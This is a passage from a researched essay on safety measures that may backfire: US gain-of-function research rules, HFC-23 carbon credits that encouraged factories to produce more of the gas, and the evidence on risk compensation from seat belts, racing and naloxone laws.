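Supporters hoped surveillance laboratories would learn from the H5N1 studies which mutations to look for. The laboratories now have more reason to look, because the virus has spread among American dairy cattle. GAO counted 41 human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025, though the virus still did not pass easily between people. But a list of mutations is an imperfect warning system, because other mutations could have the same effect and one mutation can behave differently in different strains. The list is also useless unless officials collect samples promptly and act on what they find.

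The benefit for vaccines is more doubtful. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that research of this kind had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the four said it had helped scientists test whether a Covid-19 vaccine worked. A sceptic argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, where a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory may never appear.

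This disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. Supporters count basic knowledge that vaccine developers use years later, while critics want to see a product that came directly from the experiments. GAO also had little research to assess, since seven of the eleven publications in its literature search were commentaries and only two were research articles. Nobody has shown that the research cuts pandemic deaths by 0.4%, though a cut of that size is possible.

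### The origin of COVID-19

None of GAO's sources identified an illness or outbreak definitely caused by such research, but some suspected that Covid-19 was. Between 2014 and 2019 the Wuhan Institute of Virology received about $1.4 million from NIH and USAID, through the EcoHealth Alliance and PREDICT, to collect and study bat coronaviruses. Some of the American-funded work in Wuhan manipulated bat viruses, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes these as only distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19, so those experiments are unlikely to have produced it. Many virologists think the virus reached people from animals sold at a market in Wuhan. Others suspect a laboratory accident involving either a natural or an engineered virus. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. The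 FBI and the Department of Energy had also leaned that way, while several other American intelligence agencies had leaned towards a natural origin. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data it requested. The White House has endorsed the laboratory explanation, but the question remains unresolved. If an accident did cause the pandemic, the harm far exceeded any benefit yet shown for this research, though American funding would share the blame only if it had made the accident more likely.

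### American rules from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014, a few months after CDC's accidents with anthrax and H5N1, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, introduced a review for proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic virus. Funding agencies decided which of their own proposals to send for review, which was the system's weak point. In 2023 GAO urged HHS to standardise its terms and tell the public more about who reviewed proposals. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

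In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that covered more experiments and required the closest scrutiny for research on extinct pathogens. Lipsitch gave it an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists found its wording vague. The new policy took more than a year, and in the meantime agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). Critics pointed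 out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July, bars federal funding for research that would have any of seven results:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules
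- weakening immunity or vaccines against the agent
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues the agent infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban applies to research that seeks or achieves one of these results, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if it could also cause serious harm to society, such as an uncontrolled outbreak. If a result is only possible, a new independent board must check that the ban does not cover the project. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

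Whether the ban covers an experiment therefore depends largely on the difference between a substantial risk and a possibility, which the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) calls ambiguous. Reviewers must also weigh potential medical benefits against the harm, so two who agree about an experiment's danger could still disagree about whether it is banned. Lipsitch said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). It could be too permissive because scientists make the first assessment of their own work, and too restrictive because the penalties give them a reason to avoid any experiment that might be covered. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

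In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, says he would rather the government invest in safer facilities and better training than prohibit useful research. Those investments would reduce the risk from ordinary accidents but not address the danger that Esvelt described, because someone can misuse a published result however safely a laboratory obtained it.

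The policy does not ban privately funded experiments; such a ban would require action by Congress. It also largely exempts work done only on computers, although officials will monitor advances that combine biology with AI. The policy does not clearly cover tests of unaltered wild viruses, because six of the seven results involve changing an agent or its host and the seventh involves recreating a lost agent.

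Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent board. The policy sets the deadline for guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another. By early December 2026, the 90-day and 120-day deadlines had passed, but agencies do not appear to have announced the board or published the guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements.

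NIH has moved further on general laboratory safety. In August, its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all research with biohazards. The rules would cover every project at an institution that receives NIH money, including projects that other funders pay for. Comments closed on 19 October.

NIH has also restricted virus hunting. GHTC's *NIH's termination of the CREID network ended UWARN* (2026) reports that in June 2025 NIH closed its network of research centres on emerging diseases, which ended a project that connected laboratories across several continents to develop defences against new viruses. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that NIH revived the network in October 2026 but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider at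 odds with the network's purpose. Esvelt had proposed a narrower limit that would have stopped the laboratory tests but still let scientists monitor the places where animals infect people.

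## Carbon credits that paid factories to make more of a greenhouse gas

Nobody can observe what virologists would have done without their grants. There is better evidence of what factories would have done without the carbon credits they earned by destroying HFC-23, because two of them kept running through periods when they could earn nothing for destroying the gas.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used in air conditioning and refrigeration and as a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a factory typically makes 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. The gas has no major commercial use, and factories in developing countries used to release it into the air. The UN based the credits on an estimate that a tonne of HFC-23 causes as much warming over a century as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

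### How the credits worked

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, set emission limits for industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in industrialised countries could buy these credits, which allowed them to emit more.

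A credit for a reduction that never really happened therefore added a tonne to total emissions. A factory could harm the climate this way even if it destroyed all the extra HFC-23 it made, because the credits allowed a European power station, for example, to burn more coal.

The CDM passes the purpose test because cutting emissions was a real purpose of the scheme, although many buyers mainly wanted a cheap way to meet their targets. Nineteen HFC-23 projects joined: eleven in China, five in India and one each in Argentina, Mexico and South Korea. *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011), a paper by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), reports that these projects had received 277 million credits by April 2011, 48% of all credits issued under the CDM.

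### What a kilogram of refrigerant earned

Suppose that a factory's by-product rate is 3% and a credit sells for €10, a realistic price in the scheme's early years. One kilogram of HCFC-22 then earns:

- 1 kg of HCFC-22 × 3% = 0.03 kg of HFC-23
- 0.03 kg × 11,700 = 351 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent
- 0.351 tonnes × €10 = €3.51 in credits

Destroying the waste gas cost about €0.09 per kilogram of HCFC-22, which left €3.42 of the credit revenue. The refrigerant sold for about €1.60 wholesale in late 2005, so a factory could earn more than twice as much from its waste as from its product. Credits later peaked above €24, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, each kilogram of refrigerant produced would have earned more than €8 in credits.

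The credits also rewarded inefficiency. Making HFC-23 uses up raw materials, so a factory would normally try to make as little as possible. But at €10 a credit, a factory that cut its by-product rate from 3% to 1.5% would lose about €1.75 in credits per kilogram of refrigerant, more than the refrigerant was worth.

Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, estimated that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion ($6 billion) up to 2012, and that industrialised countries could have paid the factories directly to capture and destroy the gas for less than €100 million. One planned incinerator in Quzhou, China, would cost $5 million and earn about $500 million in credits, according to a New York Times report quoted in SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*.

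Wara's comparison shows that the buyers paid far too much. It doesn't show that the factories made extra gas, because they could have collected most of this money by changing only what they did with their waste.

China taxed the revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65%. A law requiring factories to destroy the gas might have ended the credits, so governments had a reason not to pass one.

### How factories responded to the limits

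UN officials saw the danger early and limited what a factory could claim. Under the rules that covered most of the projects, only factories with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004 could join. Each year, a factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than its highest annual output in that period. The by-product rate it could claim was its lowest annual rate from those years or 3%, whichever was lower.

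DuPont, which kept the rate at its American factory as low as 1.3%, had argued for a limit at about that level. Factories in developing countries replied that they could not match it, and the UN board settled on 3%.

The limits also depended on output in years that had not ended when the UN announced the scheme in 2003, so factories could still raise output to secure a higher limit. Output at participating factories grew by about 50% between 2002 and 2004, compared with a forecast of 33%. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because demand for air conditioning in China was also growing fast.

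Records from the years after crediting began are more informative. They show that factories produced less waste gas during periods without credits, as Lambert Schneider reported in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for a rule change by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, gives details for each factory, using 163 monitoring reports from the 17 projects that had received credits by February 2010.

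Before the scheme, by-product rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied from year to year. Once the credits began, eleven of the 17 factories held their rates steady at or just above the maximum they could claim. A twelfth started below its maximum, then stayed above it in every later report. So many factories probably didn't settle this close to their individual limits by chance.

Two factories also reached their annual output limits early and ran for a whole reporting period without credits, and both had much lower by-product rates during that time. At Changshu Haike in China, the rate averaged 1.1% over five months without credits. The factory had never reported an annual rate below 1.64% before the scheme, and its rate stayed above that level while it was earning credits. It therefore made at least a third less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant when the gas earned no credits.

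The by-product rate also depends on a factory's output, which could explain a drop. But the CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001* (2010), by the UN's technical advisers, found that Changshu Haike's output was in its usual range during those months. The comparison at the other factory, Quimobásicos in Mexico, is less conclusive because its output fell sharply after it reached the limit.

The output limit affected production too. One Chinese factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The Meth Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production at the limit, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) applied a stricter test and found that monthly output fell below a quarter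 of its average at only two of the twelve projects it studied.

The by-product rates are the more convincing evidence. Customer demand could explain why a factory reached its output limit, but it can't explain the factory's rate of HFC-23 production, because customers don't buy HFC-23.

### Russian factories without a limit

Three Russian projects earned credits under Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto scheme for countries with emission limits of their own. Some destroyed HFC-23 and others destroyed sulphur hexafluoride, an even more potent greenhouse gas. The host government could approve credits without international review. Russia also had a large surplus of emission rights left over from its economic collapse in the 1990s, so it lost little by approving too many.

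The projects' original documents included safeguards against making extra waste gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, all three projects removed those safeguards in 2011 and raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. The article summarised a 2015 study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, which compared how much waste gas the projects generated before and after they could earn credits for producing more. Scientific American named two of the factories as KCKK Polymer, in the Kirov region, and HaloPolymer.

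Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that production of the factories' main product did not rise in step with the waste gas, so customer demand can't explain the extra gas. The timing also suggests that the credits were the cause, since all three projects increased their waste gas soon after dropping the safeguards. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reported that Kollmuss said the data could not prove fraud, and that Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon expert, rejected the accusation. But the causation test doesn't require fraud, because the factories may have followed the rules at the time and still made far more waste gas because it paid.

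### Whether total emissions rose

Much of the gas that the CDM factories destroyed would otherwise have gone into the air. According to the Meth Panel, some factories also destroyed gas for which they could claim no credits. Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186* (2010) says, however, that others seem to have released the gas that earned them no credits.

The limits also led to under-crediting, because a factory that would have expanded without the scheme had to destroy the waste from its added output without payment. Munnings and colleagues weighed these unpaid reductions against the credits factories received for reductions that weren't real, using twelve projects, eleven in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. This table shows their results, converted to millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A plus sign means the projects increased emissions.

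| Assumption about emissions without the credits | Most likely version of the scheme | If two factories ran only for the credits |
|---|---|---|
| Factories gradually install destruction equipment anyway | +118 | +147 |
| Each factory's emissions grow modestly until 2008 | about 0 | +40 |
| Emissions grow as fast as forecast for all developing countries | −503 | −430 |

Munnings and colleagues consider the middle row of the first column the most likely and conclude that the two errors roughly cancelled out. That result depends heavily on a growth rate suggested by one expert. The other two assumptions look less plausible, because no factory in a developing country is known to have installed the equipment without the CDM, and the high forecast includes new factories, which could not join the scheme.

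Their figures probably understate the benefit in one respect. Scientists have since raised their estimate of HFC-23's warming effect from 11,700 to 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide, so each tonne of the gas kept out of the air prevented about a quarter more warming than the credits issued for it allowed buyers to cause. If the credits are counted at the old value and the gas at the new one, the middle estimate becomes a net cut of about 130 million tonnes, and the worst becomes a net increase of about 20 million.

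The estimates also leave out any shift in production between factories. Carbon Market Watch thought that CDM factories sold their extra refrigerant and took business from competitors. Most factories in industrialised countries already destroyed their HFC-23, so moving production from them to a CDM factory created credits without cutting emissions.

The CDM projects therefore pass the causation test for at least some factories, but they probably did not increase total emissions by much and may well have reduced them. The Russian projects look worse because they had no effective limit on the extra gas. In both schemes, buyers could have prevented far more warming with the same money.

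### New rules and the European ban

The UN board suspended the crediting rules in 2010 and considered lowering the maximum by-product rate to 1.4% or 1%, according to CDM Watch (2011), later renamed Carbon Market Watch. It chose 1% in late 2011. That cut future credits by two-thirds, but existing projects kept the old rules until their current crediting periods ended, according to a campaign group's press release, *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (PR Newswire).

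The lower rate removed the incentive to make more waste gas per tonne of refrigerant, since none of the factories was likely to get below 1%. But factories still had a strong incentive to make more refrigerant. At €10 a credit, each kilogram of refrigerant would still earn €1.17 in credits, compared with its 2005 sale price of €1.60. Carbon Market Watch had asked for a limit of 0.2%, which would have earned factories about €0.23 a kilogram, enough to cover the cost of destroying the waste gas without making extra output very profitable.

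Some of the projects' defenders had money at stake. Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reported that the World Bank defended the projects while one of its funds was under contract to buy about 130 million tonnes of credits from two of the Chinese ones. The credits were then worth about $2.2 billion.

The European Union, the largest buyer, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 1 January 2013, but let companies use them until 30 April to cover their 2012 emissions. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) argued that the high returns encouraged factories to produce as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed. This undermined another treaty, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries were phasing out most uses of HCFC-22 because it damages the ozone layer. The European Commission also thought that countries such as China could afford to destroy HFC-23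 themselves.

The credits had a narrow fault in that they paid factories for each tonne of gas destroyed, while the factories controlled how much gas there was to destroy. Paying for the incinerators and their running costs would have avoided this. So would paying to destroy a fixed stock, as the United States did with Soviet weapons.

### HFC-23 emissions since the ban

Once the credits lost their main market, factories had less reason to keep destroying the gas. Munnings and colleagues cited an estimate that the CDM factories could emit 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped destroying it. China and India announced programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions from 2015. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have reduced global emissions by 87% between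 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements instead showed that emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries that join it to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". Global emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024). But the 2023 figure was five times what countries had reported. About 40% of that year's emissions came from eastern China, according to The Daily Climate's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*.

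These emissions are poor evidence against the credits, because much of the world's HCFC-22 now comes from factories that were too new to join the CDM. The credits also had an advantage over the promises that replaced them, because the UN issued credits only after an outside auditor had confirmed how much gas a factory had destroyed.

The Montreal Protocol's scientific advisers still can't account for most HFC-23 emissions. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) puts the gap between measured and reported emissions in 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. The amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere was still rising that year, and the gas lasts for about 228 years (Scientific Assessment Panel, 2025).

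## Seat belts and the theory that protected people take more risks

Factories made extra HFC-23 because buyers paid them to destroy it. Risk compensation, the tendency of protected people to take more risks, can increase a danger without any payment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out the benefit of American car safety rules, and economists now call this the Peltzman effect. Later studies have often found that protected people take some extra risk, but seldom enough to cancel the protection.

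### The price of risky driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, energy-absorbing steering columns and penetration-resistant windscreens. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman objected that these estimates assumed people would drive the same way in a safer car.

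He thought drivers trade some safety for what he called "driving intensity", such as going faster or overtaking more often. They enjoy it and it saves them time, but it raises their risk of an accident. A safety device makes intense driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers do more of it. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so the faster driving puts them in more danger.

A textbook model in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* shows how the whole benefit of safety equipment could disappear. Suppose driving intensity equals S × r, where S is the quality of the safety equipment and r is the risk of an accident, and a driver's satisfaction equals (1 − r) × intensity. Satisfaction is then S × r × (1 − r), which is highest when r is 50%, whatever the value of S. (The risk is unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.) If S doubles, the driver doubles the intensity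 and the risk stays at 50%. An engineer who expected no change in driving would have predicted a fall to 25%.

This result depends on the formula for satisfaction. When driving intensely is less dangerous, the driver is tempted to accept more risk, but being better off makes the driver want less risk. These two effects are equal under this formula but would not be with other preferences, so the theory gives a reason to expect some offset but doesn't determine its size.

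### Peltzman's data and his critics

Peltzman measured the offset by using past trends in road deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. The actual rate was no lower. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he wrote that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" and called this the study's most certain result. Fewer car occupants had died than he would have expected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had, and there were more non-fatal accidents. This pattern appeared in his data over time but not when he compared different places.

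Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths and to some of his proxy measures. Motorcyclist deaths were a particular problem, since they may rise simply because more people ride motorcycles. When Robertson allowed for this and removed the doubtful proxies, the same kind of model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

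Other economists also found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most tests had found some offset, but those tests used aggregate data, which make it hard to separate drivers' reactions from other changes on the roads.

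Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the theory, and says in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. He has never advised against wearing a seat belt.

### How many more crashes would cancel the benefit

The number of deaths equals the number of crashes times the chance of death in each. If protection cuts that chance by a share s, and crashes rise by a share c, deaths stay the same when:

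(1 − s) × (1 + c) = 1, or c = s/(1 − s)

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) cites a government survey of laboratory evidence, which concluded that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If belts prevent 45% of these deaths, crashes would have to rise by about 82% (0.45/0.55) to cancel the benefit.

| Cut in the chance of death per crash | Rise in crashes that cancels it |
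|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 17% | 20% |
| 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 900% |

It therefore takes a much smaller rise in crashes to cancel weak protection than strong protection. This makes Peltzman's result less strange. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, the devices cut deaths by only about 17%, and a 20% rise in equally serious crashes would have cancelled that. The cut was this small partly because many people did not wear their belts.

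The formula covers only the people who have the protection. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people, such as pedestrians and cyclists, died on American roads each year. Suppose everyone went from never wearing a belt to always wearing one, and crashes of every kind rose by the same percentage. If that rise were 65%, total deaths would return to 40,000 a year, with about 3,250 fewer deaths among occupants and about 3,250 more among people outside the cars.

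### Wilde's fixed level of risk

Under Peltzman's theory, drivers can keep some of the extra safety. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde 1982), the psychologist Gerald Wilde made the stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the adjustment Wilde describes to a thermostat. Drivers become less careful when they sense less risk than they are willing to accept, and more careful when they sense more. Better brakes or roads may reduce accidents for a while, but the rate per hour of driving returns to its old level once people notice the change. If Wilde is right, this always cancels the protection, and only measures that change what people want, such as rewards for driving without accidents, have a lasting effect.

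His best-known evidence comes from Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to the earlier trend as drivers realised that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde, Robertson and Pless debate the episode in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. It is good evidence that people respond to danger they can sense. But it can be explained without a fixed target level of risk, since anyone who drives more carefully when frightened would behave the same way.

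The long-run figures are a bigger problem for Wilde. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans notes that American deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Some rural main roads were also more than nine times as deadly per mile as urban motorways. Wilde's theory concerns accidents per hour or per person, and the ILO Encyclopaedia reports no downward trend per person after accounting for periods of high unemployment. Evans replies that converting the figures from miles to hours can't remove differences this large. He also complains that the theory changed whenever evidence contradicted it. There is little reason to think people hold actual risk constant, though they may well adjust their driving to the risk they perceive.

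### Belt laws in the United States

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav could test for riskier driving better than Peltzman could, because American states made wearing seat belts compulsory at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by the end of 1995. The two economists collected data on belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997.

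When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer occupant deaths. In a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars, and some earlier researchers had taken similar results as support for Peltzman. But people are also more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

Belt use within a state could still rise because its roads were becoming more dangerous, so they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced. They argued that the timing of a law depended mainly on politics, such as a governor's agenda, and found no sign that earlier trends in deaths had affected it. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, raised it by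 about 11.

Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among people outside cars, whom riskier driving would endanger and belts would not protect, did not change significantly, and neither did the number of accidents in the 17 states for which Cohen and Einav had data.

Higher belt use may still have increased deaths among people outside cars. In one version of the analysis, a 1% rise in belt use prevented about 47 occupant deaths a year, while the top of the 95% range for other people implies about 10 extra deaths. In another version, the top of the range would cancel about 40% of the lives saved. The occupant estimate already includes the effect of any extra crashes occupants had. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial partial offset, but not with a full one.

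In some versions of the analysis, the stricter laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. The association disappeared when the researchers measured deaths differently, and it remains unexplained.

The government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the gap to the government's use of belt-wearing rates among drivers in fatal crashes rather than among drivers in general, so on their account it is not a sign of riskier driving.

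Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. The stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, but the estimated effect of the weaker laws depended on the method. Most of their tests showed no change in deaths among people outside cars. But when they gave more populous states more weight, three of four tests showed an increase in these deaths after a state moved from weak to strict enforcement. Belt laws may therefore have led to some riskier driving, but they have clearly reduced deaths overall.

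### Racing drivers

Stronger evidence of risk compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal that race records let him compare the same drivers on the same tracks and in the same weather as their cars became safer. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used such records from 1972 to 1993. Drivers became more reckless and had more accidents, but total injuries still fell, according to the racing news site Jayski (2007).

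Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports that he found a 10% improvement in driver safety made drivers up to 3.8% more reckless. If crashes rose by the same 3.8%, injuries would fall by 6.6% instead of 10%, so drivers would lose about a third of the benefit. Crashes would have to rise by 11% to cancel all of it.

Some of the added danger fell on other people. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examines a rule that required race car drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents became more frequent and the risk to spectators and pit crews rose.

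Formula One is a rare case in which drivers' extra risk-taking fully offset safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that, on average, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. But racing drivers win by going slightly faster than their rivals, so they have much more to gain from extra risk than commuters do.

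### Naloxone and opioid use

American states passed laws making it easier to get naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Some economists worried that people would use opioids more dangerously if they were less likely to die. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this by comparing states that passed their laws at different times. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee 2018) reported that the laws led to more emergency room visits and more opioid-related theft, with no fall in deaths nationally and a 14% rise in the Midwest. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee 2022), again found more visits and theft and no measurable fall in deaths.

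Critics replied that they would expect more emergency room visits even if nobody used drugs differently, because people who receive naloxone are supposed to go to hospital. They also said the study period was too short and the laws too varied, the health writer Jan Greene reports. Doleac and Mukherjee re-analysed parts of their data and stood by their conclusions. Deaths are a better measure of harm than hospital visits, but they depend heavily on the drug supply, and the potent opioid fentanyl was spreading in the same years.

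*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion about deaths. It used death records from 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. A study of 44 states, *Naloxone expansion is not associated with increases in adolescent heroin use* (2023), found no sign that teenagers had become more likely to use heroin or inject drugs.

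The most direct challenge came in January 2026, when Alexeev reported in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* that their study had the wrong dates for some laws, used Google search data whose origin could not be verified, and calculated statistical significance incorrectly. After correcting these problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids. This removes much of the evidence for riskier drug use, though it does not by itself show that the laws reduced deaths. The case for a full offset now looks weak, but the studies disagree too much to rule out a small one.

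### Moral hazard in insurance

Doleac and Mukherjee called the response to naloxone "moral hazard", a term from insurance. It originally meant that people take less care because someone else will pay for their losses. Risk compensation can happen even when people bear all their losses themselves, because the protection makes an accident less harmful to them.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) used state data from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. It estimated that having more insured drivers led to more deaths through moral hazard. Insurance is especially prone to this problem because it doesn't physically protect anyone in a crash. In the break-even formula, s is therefore zero, so any increase in equally serious crashes raises the number of deaths. Insurance has other benefits, such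 as compensating victims, that a count of deaths doesn't include.

### When people take more risks

In these studies, riskier behavior often offsets part of the safety gain but rarely all of it. The increase in risk-taking seems to be larger when people notice the protection, when they gain from taking risks and when other people bear some of the harm.

Drivers can feel better brakes or tyres every time they use them, and they adjust their driving in response. In Munich, researchers randomly gave taxi drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The drivers with anti-lock brakes had just as many accidents overall, although their crashes were probably less severe. In an experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers pulled out in front of an oncoming car. A faster-accelerating car gave them half a second more to spare, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps. By contrast,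 Evans knew of no measurable response to protection that drivers can't see, such as steel beams inside car doors.

Drivers notice their seat belts, but belts matter only in a crash, which most drivers think unlikely. Evans thought this explained why belt laws have had so little effect on how people drive. He judged that drivers' reactions could reduce the expected benefit by up to 10%, or increase it by up to 20% because fastening a belt might remind people to be careful.

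The incentive to take risks explains much of the difference between racing and ordinary driving. The evidence that people take more risks when others bear the harm is weaker. Pit crews faced more danger when NASCAR drivers became safer, but Cohen and Einav found no clear increase in pedestrian deaths. Theory still gives good reason to expect this effect, because drivers who ignore the danger to pedestrians will take more risk than if they bore it themselves.

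Protection that feels stronger than it is can do more harm than good. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, in which cars hit 177 people at the painted crossings and 31 at the others. The painted crossings were busier, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. The painted crossings may also have been in more dangerous places, which could explain part of the difference. A false sense of security can also affect bigger decisions, such as building homes behind flood walls.

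## Levees and firefighting that let larger disasters build up

A levee is a bank or wall that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops ordinary floods, but a big enough flood will go over it or break through, and may do more damage because many more people may live behind the levee by then. Similarly, firefighters put out most fires while they are small, which can leave more fuel for the fires they can't stop and make those fires worse.

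### Gilbert White's argument about flood walls

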